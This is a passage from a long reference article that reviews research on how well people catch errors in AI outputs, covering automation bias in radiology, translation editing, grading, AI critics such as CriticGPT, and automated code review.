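The 44% is probably higher than it would be for a full range of errors, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that an expert could not verify from the video itself. Experts can miss errors of that kind. In one video, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. All 12 experts, scoring it unaided, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel caught the mistake. This error was in the video, not the AI's output, but the same gap in knowledge would also hide an AI's error.

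Experts often left their own scores unchanged after objecting to the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that noticing a bad output doesn't necessarily lead people to change their ratings. Leaving a score unchanged was often sensible in this design, because the experts had scored every video before they saw the AI's output, and those who were already right had nothing to change. When the AI's score was a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved towards it, or about 11 out of 312 decisions.

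Because the revision rate was low, a team that monitored such a system only through changes to the experts' scores would miss many of their objections, which showed up in the agreement ratings. A single researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments, but four other ways of setting them barely changed how well the agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores.

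### Drafts that read too well

If fluency hides errors, editors should miss more of them in a draft that sounds more natural. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, tested this with 12 second-year master's students in translation. GPT-5 translated a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied, natural French that did not copy English structures. Six students corrected the more literal draft, and the other six corrected the more idiomatic one. They had 110 minutes and could use the internet, but not machine translation.

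Two experienced translators marked the errors in both drafts and then judged what each student did with them. The figures below are averages of their judgments.

| Average per student | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Left unaddressed | 15.3 (49%) | 17.0 (71%) |
| Properly fixed | 9.5 (31%) | 3.8 (16%) |
| Changed but not properly fixed | 6.3 (20%) | 3.3 (14%) |

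The idiomatic draft started with 24 errors, seven fewer than the literal draft. After editing, about 20 errors remained wholly or partly unfixed in the idiomatic draft and about 22 in the literal draft, so the gap had shrunk from seven errors to about two. The paper's figure of 15.2% for errors properly fixed in the idiomatic draft is wrong because the paper divides one student's total by 31 errors instead of 24.

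In one passage, the editorial describes a war "that has horrified European populations". The literal draft kept the phrase. In the idiomatic draft, the war had deeply shocked "les opinions publiques" (public opinion), with "European" left out. Three of the six students did not restore the word. The omission may have been harder to notice because "européenne" appears earlier in the French sentence, where it describes the EU's response to the war.

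Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students may have trusted natural French too much, or relaxed because the draft needed less rewriting. Their other explanation is that an idiomatic translation is harder to compare with its source because its words and clauses don't line up with the English, whereas an editor can check a literal draft phrase by phrase.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The drafts differed in their errors as well as their fluency, and the translators thought some of the errors in the idiomatic draft were more serious. Individual students also varied widely, and random assignment can't reliably balance such differences between groups of six. According to one of the translators, a student with the literal draft left 81% of its errors unaddressed, a higher share than several students left in the idiomatic draft.

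### Errors that the editors add

A plausible draft can also lead people to change things that are right. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas studied 20 undergraduates who used ChatGPT to translate a 127-word German news item about inflation into Spanish and then corrected the translation. The researchers compared each student's corrected text with the ChatGPT draft it came from and classified 132 passages.

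| What happened to the passage | Number |
|---|---|
| Student corrected a machine error | 37 |
| Student left a machine error in place | 23 |
| Student replaced a machine error with a different error | 7 |
| Student made a right passage wrong | 28 |
| Student changed a right passage to another right version | 37 |

The drafts contained 67 errors and the finished texts 58. Only 37 of the students' 109 classified changes, about a third, corrected an error, and the students introduced 28 errors elsewhere. Of the 58 errors that remained, 35 were in wording that the students had written themselves.

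Most of the machine errors that students missed left the sentence grammatical. Students corrected three of twelve tense errors and ten of seventeen terminology errors. A common German past tense can correspond to either of two Spanish ones, and the choice depends partly on whether the news item ties an event to a particular month or quarter, so a wrong tense can look normal when a student reads the sentence by itself. By contrast, they corrected seven typographical errors. The students' German was closer to intermediate than to the upper-intermediate level their course aimed for, which would have made errors of meaning harder to see.

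All 132 passages come from 12 of the students. Mihalache and Varela Salinas recorded none for the other eight and describe their texts as free of errors. The method also counted corrected machine errors as instances, so this would be possible only if all eight drafts needed no correction. That seems unlikely, because the other 12 drafts averaged more than five errors each. The totals therefore cover only 12 students working on a very short text and don't give a reliable rate for the class.

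### Outputs that reviewers call perfect

In everyday work, nobody has marked the errors in advance, so the reviewer's verdict may be the only record of them. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded their use of AI for coursework. The students rated the accuracy of 962 outputs. They rated 790 (82%) as perfect and reported minor flaws in 167 and major errors in five.

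The researchers did not check the AI's outputs independently, so these ratings don't show whether the AI was usually right or the students usually missed its mistakes. "Perfect" was also the easiest answer to give in the journal, because students who chose a lower rating had to describe what they had done about the problem. Objecting therefore took extra work, as it does when reviewers have to type a corrected emission figure. Shakiba and Chaffey acknowledge that this may have influenced the ratings.

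Even the 172 criticised outputs provide little evidence about students' ability to find errors. In 74% of these cases, the student complained that the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too generic or too complicated for the project. Only 29 cases (17%) involved something the student thought was incorrect. A student can notice that a list of requirements is too long for the project without noticing that one of them is technically impossible. The balance of complaints may be reasonable, because the course concentrated on requirements and design, where suitability matters a great deal.

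Even if all 29 of those complaints were justified, we can't tell from the journals what share of such errors the students caught, because we don't know how many of the 962 outputs contained one. If 5% did, the students caught 29 out of 48, or 60%, but if 20% did, they caught 29 out of 192, or 15%.

The students' confidence doesn't show whether the AI was good or the students were undemanding reviewers. On a five-point scale, the same student was on average 0.43 points less confident when judging an output they thought had minor flaws than one they thought was perfect. But a student who misses an error sees no flaw that would lower their confidence, so they can rate a flawed output "perfect" with high confidence. To find out, someone with the right knowledge would have to check a random sample of the 790 outputs the students accepted.

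## Setting the conditions of review

Before review starts, an organiser decides what to tell reviewers about the source of an output, whether to show them the AI's answer before they form their own, how many errors they will encounter and how long they will work. The organiser also decides how much work an objection takes and whether to pay for accuracy. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people objected less when they had to type a correction, and a bonus made no clear difference.

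### Telling reviewers that the output came from an AI

Reviewers can treat the same wrong answer differently depending on who they think produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 school teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to either "a colleague" or an algorithmic grading system.

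The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, because the student had four of the five parts right and deserved an 8. The others saw one that was too lenient, because the student had only one part right and deserved a 2. A list beside the exercise showed which parts were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark without judging the answers themselves. They then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

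| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (*p* = 0.69) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, but that figure covers only harsh marks and depends on statistical adjustment. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for the teacher's subject and county raises the difference to 0.26 points, and adding personal characteristics such as age and experience raises it to 0.30, which is 22% of 1.38. Because the labels were random, the raw difference is also a reasonable estimate, so 14% to 22% is a fairer summary than 22% alone.

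The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to +0.41 points, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A model of both groups together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The table also shows that teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, whichever label they saw. Every mark was originally off by three points. On average, about half of that error remained for harsh marks and over 60% for lenient ones. A school worried about inflated marks therefore still has reason for concern, even though the labels had no effect.

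Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful. Teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper also reports these ratings inconsistently. It states in one place that teachers rated human graders as more able in both situations, and in another that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh.

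Familiarity with technology did not seem to protect teachers from the effect on harsh marks. The effect was significant only among teachers who rated their own technological skills highly, although the differences between such groups are uncertain.

### An AI result and a familiar test

Doctors in Denmark made the opposite mistake and gave an AI too little weight. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 primary care physicians to assess six hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. In half of the experiment, the result came from a dipstick, a paper strip that doctors routinely use to test urine. In the other half, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted infection from the patient's records.

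The dipstick and the AI tool were both described as giving a positive result for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones. Yet physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Of the physicians with the AI tool, 34% barely changed their estimates for most patients, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

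Suppose a doctor starts with an estimate of 50%. A positive result should raise it to 80 / (80 + 40), or 67%. A negative result, which 20% of infected and 60% of uninfected patients would get, should lower it to 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. The negative result therefore carries more information. The next table extends this example using the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated.

| Estimate after starting at 50% | Correct answer | With the dipstick | With the AI tool |
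|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians interpreted the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, they shifted their estimates about 15 points in either direction, as if a negative result were no more informative than a positive one. Huang and colleagues point out that medical training teaches that a negative dipstick helps rule out infection. Nobody had taught the physicians a rule for the AI, and stating its accuracy was not enough. The error carried over into treatment, where physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

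Some of the physicians' caution may have been reasonable, because the AI tool used diagnoses and prescriptions from the patient's records, some of which the physicians had already seen in the case description. An AI result that partly repeats what a doctor already knows should affect the doctor's judgment less than a separate chemical test of the same overall accuracy. This overlap can't easily explain why physicians discounted negative results so much more than positive ones.

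Physicians who saw both results made a different mistake. Huang and colleagues told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added no information, but these physicians changed their estimates as much as those who were told that the results were independent. In low-risk cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled antibiotic prescriptions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists make both kinds of mistake with AI predictions.

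The teachers compared an AI with a colleague and could see that the suggested mark was wrong, while the doctors compared it with an instrument they had used for years and could not check either result. There is no general "AI effect" that an organiser can correct for in advance. A team can measure its own effect by showing similar reviewers the same outputs under different labels. Removing the label would stop it from influencing reviewers, but they would also lose a useful clue about which errors to look for, since machines and colleagues make different ones.

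### What happens when the AI answers first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer while still forming an opinion may never form an independent one. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how large the resulting errors can be. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

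| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a great deal of difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got most of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which in practice could send healthy women for more tests.

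If these rates applied throughout the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion without checking it would have been right 70% of the time. The less experienced readers followed wrong suggestions and also rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

These figures don't establish rates for a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were simulated and that the first ten served to make the system look credible. The accuracy figures also compare different sets of mammograms, so they don't show how each radiologist would have done on the wrongly labelled ones without the suggestions.

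*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that comparison on a smaller scale. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 judgments, so the last result is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from being misled by the AI.

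### Judging first

The organiser can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgment. The reviewer then sees both and can change their mind. A disagreement prompts a second look, and the organiser can later use the recorded answer to check whether the AI corrected the reviewer or misled them.

An online experiment published in 2021 tested three ways of making people think before they take an AI's advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion at once, with or without a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or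 wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers analysed results from 199 people, after excluding 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | Decide first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the extra steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without AI still did much better. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a click or a delay. Dratsch suggested showing radiologists confidence levels as a safeguard, but in this experiment adding a confidence note did not significantly improve on the plain explanation.

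Accuracy over all meals was almost the same with and without the extra steps, which implies that they lowered accuracy when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the rounded averages in the table, people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion at once and in about 67% when they had to take an extra step. If these estimates hold, the extra steps raise accuracy by about 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by about 5 when it is right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. With a more accurate AI, an organiser would need another reason to use them, for example that accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

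A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 outputs. If reviewers decide on their own answer before seeing the output, the added time depends on the task. Picking a category takes little time, but checking a translation this way would require the reviewer to translate the text first. For long drafts, a reviewer could instead write down the few facts that matter most, such as the dose or the total, before opening the draft.

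Participants reacted fairly mildly to the extra steps. They rated the system as significantly more complex with them (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction scores are a poor way to choose between these designs.

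In two experiments from 2026, all participants made their own judgment before they saw any result. The experts in the EduPanel experiment rarely moved their scores towards a planted wrong score from the AI. The radiologists' errors suggest a much stronger pull, but the tasks differ and no group of experts in EduPanel saw the AI's scores first. In the other experiment, committing to an estimate may have made the Danish physicians reluctant to change it. Such reluctance limits the harm from wrong AI outputs, but also the benefit from correct ones. It can't explain why the physicians neglected the AI tool, though, because those with the dipstick followed the same order and revised their estimates much more.

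A second look with AI can also remove errors that the reviewer made alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that ten readers assessed first without AI and then with it. In the first round, six marked a suspicious area that was a false alarm. In the second, two did so, when the AI gave the areas it had marked scores of 35% or less for suspicion of cancer. One case can't show how often this happens, but detecting it requires recording readers' answers both without and with AI.

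### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to airport luggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

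The worked example at the start of this reference kept the reviewer's detection rate constant as the system improved. If rarity affects the review of AI outputs in the same way, that assumption is too optimistic. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. Missed errors then drop from 20 to 4 per 1,000 outputs. The improvement is still worthwhile, but missed errors fall by 80% while the system's errors fall by 90%.

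Two changes could produce the same fall in detection. A reviewer who rarely encounters an error may come to expect correct outputs and demand more evidence before objecting, which is a change of criterion. Or the reviewer may stop paying attention to some of the outputs. The next table uses invented rates to show how to tell these apart. In the last column, the reviewer checks three quarters of the outputs as carefully as before and accepts the rest unread.

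| | Errors common | Errors rare, stricter criterion | Errors rare, a quarter unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 5% | 11% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The two cases have the same detection rate but different false alarm rates. Among 1,000 correct outputs, the reviewer with the stricter criterion raises 50 false alarms and the inattentive one about 110. This difference is easy to measure when errors are rare, because there are plenty of correct outputs. The difference is less clear if the reviewer reads every output but stops sooner, because that can reduce both rates in much the same way as a stricter criterion. Reading times can then help to tell the two cases apart.

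In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that a change of criterion could explain most of their results. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better criterion failed, but a short practice session with frequent targets and feedback after each image worked. An organiser could copy this with a brief practice set of wrong outputs before each session. If the reviewer has stopped reading, practice may help less than shorter sessions or a change of task.

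The experiments on AI advice reveal little about how reviewers handle rare errors because they include so many errors. Every suggested mark in the teachers' experiment was wrong, as were 30% of the scored suggestions in Dratsch's and a quarter of those in the meal experiment. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effect of rarity directly. They gave radiologists a set of screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. The radiologists read the set without AI and, six weeks later, with it. Radiologists' original decisions on these mammograms in routine screening were also available, so they can be compared with the decisions made in the experiment.

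A high share of errors in a test probably makes reviewers look better than they are in daily work, because they expect errors. It could also have the opposite effect. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes may learn to distrust the system, while someone who has seen 500 right answers in a row has good reason to trust it. Dratsch's experiment imitates such a run on a tiny scale by starting with ten right suggestions.

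### Time and volume

A daily quota sets a reading speed, even if the organiser doesn't intend it to. At the illustrative speeds used earlier, a quick check takes 0.7 seconds per word and a careful one 1.5, so a 500-word report takes just under 6 minutes or 12.5 minutes. In seven hours without a break, a reviewer can check 72 reports quickly or 33 carefully. A target of 60 reports allows 7 minutes for each, which is close to the pace of a quick check and too fast for even a conscientious reviewer to check them all carefully.

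It is harder to say how many extra errors get through at the higher speed. The live captioning experiment by Kuhn and colleagues put people under severe time pressure, but it had no unhurried group for comparison. It is also unclear whether time pressure makes reviewers rely on AI more or less. Goulas and colleagues suggest that time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI's mark or more on their own judgment, but their experiment tested neither.

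Long sessions raise a similar problem. RSNA reports that both experienced and inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment read faster as they went on. They may have got used to the software, come to trust its suggestions or grown tired. Reading faster doesn't by itself show that they missed more, and time didn't predict mistakes in the emissions experiment either.

A team can test whether its review sessions are too long by putting outputs in random order and comparing reviewers' decisions early and late in the session. Without random order, the hard cases may cluster at the end. The comparison also needs many known errors. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 in the first hour and 18 of 30 in the last, detection has fallen from 80% to 60%, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. With 100 known errors in each hour, the same fall would be clear. To decide what to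 change, the team can compare false alarms from the same hours. If they have also fallen sharply, tired reviewers may have become reluctant to object. If they have stayed level or risen, reviewers are getting worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones and need a break.

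## Giving the reviewer critiques, sources and tests

A reviewer who would miss an error alone may catch it with the help of a critique, a source or a test. A critique here is a model's comment that points to a supposed error and gives a reason. It can be wrong, so the reviewer has to judge the critique as well as the output. A source or a test can settle whether there is an error without relying on anyone's opinion, as long as it addresses the right question.

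Reviewers can check some critiques with a test but not others, as an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". A critic model flagged this as insecure because another folder could have a similar name. A programmer can confirm the problem by reading the code that checks the path, or by running the function on "/safedir-old/notes.txt", which it should reject but will open. Testing it on "/home/notes.txt" would not reveal the bug, because the function correctly rejects that file. The critic also flagged that the function could read files but not write to them. No test can determine whether that is a fault, because it depends on what the user wanted.

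### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a passage and to point out flaws in such summaries. They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

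Some of the summaries came from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. They later checked whether the labellers had found it, and judged whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
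| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Labellers without critiques missed 73% of the planted flaws, and critiques helped labellers find about a quarter of those. Labellers with critiques made more criticisms in total, but the share that were valid hardly changed, so they also made more invalid ones.

Labellers also judged the model's own summaries more harshly when they had critiques. They criticised 78% of these summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had planted flaws in these summaries, so the lower ratings could reflect real flaws or a willingness to accept poor critiques. Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

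### Critic alone, person alone and both together

McAleese and colleagues then studied critiques of code, using CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed short programs by ChatGPT, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors had planted subtle bugs in some of the programs. The researchers gave them access to a critic and asked them to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Other programs contained natural bugs that a reviewer had already caught in ordinary work.

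CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. According to McAleese and colleagues, this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know particular software libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot.

With the natural bugs, the researchers also tested having contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to.

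| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Raters who did not know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time, and the combined reviews to the contractors' 60% of the time. Contractors covered more problems with CriticGPT's help, and their main contribution was removing bugs it had invented. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, possibly because they found nothing more to add or because they had stopped looking.

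*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives some evidence that critiques can draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the output, much as confidence marks can. In this experiment with 29 developers, those who started from a review by ChatGPT kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They did not find a larger number of serious faults than developers did in fully manual reviews.

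Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could change the balance between the two by adjusting the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but they did not know which balance would be best for the people using it.

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that had already passed review. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this gap probably came from CriticGPT's selection of answers to recheck, since the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. The gap therefore doesn't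 measure how much a critique improves a reviewer's reading.

In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-competition problem was correct, and could not run either one. Critiques did not significantly help them, because the critics could not spot these bugs either.

Critics also make mistakes when giving a simple verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan (2025) had two models, now outdated, judge whether each of 492 pieces of AI-written code worked. GPT-4o was right in 68.5% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 64%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when they judge code without running tests.

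### When the reviewer and the critic miss the same errors

Suppose a reviewer and a critic each catch 60 of 100 errors. If their misses are independent, the critic catches 60% of the 40 errors the reviewer misses, or 24, and together they catch 84. If they miss the same 40 errors, together they catch only 60, and the reviewer has spent time reading critiques without finding any more errors.

Like confidence marks, critiques have to cover errors that the reviewer would otherwise miss.

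| Errors the critic catches | Of these, errors the reviewer would miss | Caught together |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 84 |
| 60 | 8 | 68 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 |

A team can look for a critic like the one in the last row by collecting errors that its reviewers have missed and counting how many each critic finds.

These totals hold only if the reviewer accepts every valid critique and reads as carefully as before. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a quarter of the 24 useful critiques, the total falls from 84 to 78. If the reviewer accepts every valid critique but skims the output and finds only 40 errors alone, the total falls to 76.

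Training can lead a critic to miss some of the same errors as the reviewer. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on criticisms from the same pool of labellers who later used it, so it may have learned to notice what they already noticed. A critic can also share blind spots with the model that wrote the draft, in which case it catches fewer of that model's errors, whoever the reviewer is.

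### Automated code review at work

Software companies now use model critics routinely. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues check before the changes become part of the main program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that reviews every pull request at OpenAI. The paper reports that a model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code.

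Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers bypass a tool that wastes their time. By their reasoning, a comment is worth posting if

*P* × *S* > *V* + (1 − *P*) × *F*

*P* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the time a right comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check the comment, and *F* is the extra time a false alarm wastes. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth posting if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a slip that would take 6 minutes to fix later, the chance has to be above 94%.

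This calculation leaves out how people interpret a review without comments. If a team treats one as proof that the code is safe, nobody looks for the errors the tool missed or held back. Trębacz and colleagues call this kind of overreliance a serious risk.

Companies have published several measures of how well these tools work, but they are hard to compare:

- At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments.
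- *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a figure of 73.8% for automated comments resolved at the appliance maker Beko, but points out that closing a comment is not the same as repairing the problem.
- Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that engineers marked less than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect.

None of these figures is a precision rate. An author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and an engineer who ignores a finding may not mark it as incorrect. Anthropic also reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%, a claim that InfoQ (2026) repeated in its coverage of the tool. More comments may well mean more errors caught, but we can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many errors the code contained. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these tools to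 customers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on problems that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed. The test left out errors that the earlier model missed, so it probably overstates recall. The tool found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, which uses the same underlying model as the tool. This could be because the tool and Codex miss the same kinds of errors, although Trębacz and colleagues suggest that one kind of code may be harder to check than the other. They consider the tool similarly effective on both. Pull request authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on those written by people.

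Asking reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing an AI's critique may conflict with what programmers prefer. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to start with the AI's review, although this depended on how well they knew the code. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them catch more errors.

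### Why explanations make wrong answers more acceptable

A critique gives the reviewer reasons to doubt an output, unlike an explanation, which usually supports it. A model that gives a wrong answer can often write a plausible explanation for it too, which gives the reviewer another reason to accept the answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this with 1,626 people and three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, so nobody could do especially well just by following it. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short argument.

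On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes themselves.

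One of the book reviews shows how an explanation can mislead. The review starts with praise but ends with criticism, and the AI wrongly classed it as positive. If the software highlights only the praise, a reader may never reach the criticism. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for both answers. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations but did not raise their overall accuracy.

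Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with a response to each question from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Responses came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web themselves. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pooled rates and count a rejected wrong answer as a caught error.

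| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 78% | 17% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 73% | 32% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With both | 80% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations mainly raised the criterion, making people less willing to object, while sources improved their sensitivity.

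The negative values of *d′* mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary questions, but the comparison between types of response is still useful.

The best combination depends on how much harm a missed error would do. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people given only sources would accept 68 wrong answers and reject 239 right ones. If they were also given explanations, they would accept 77 wrong answers but reject only 181 right ones.

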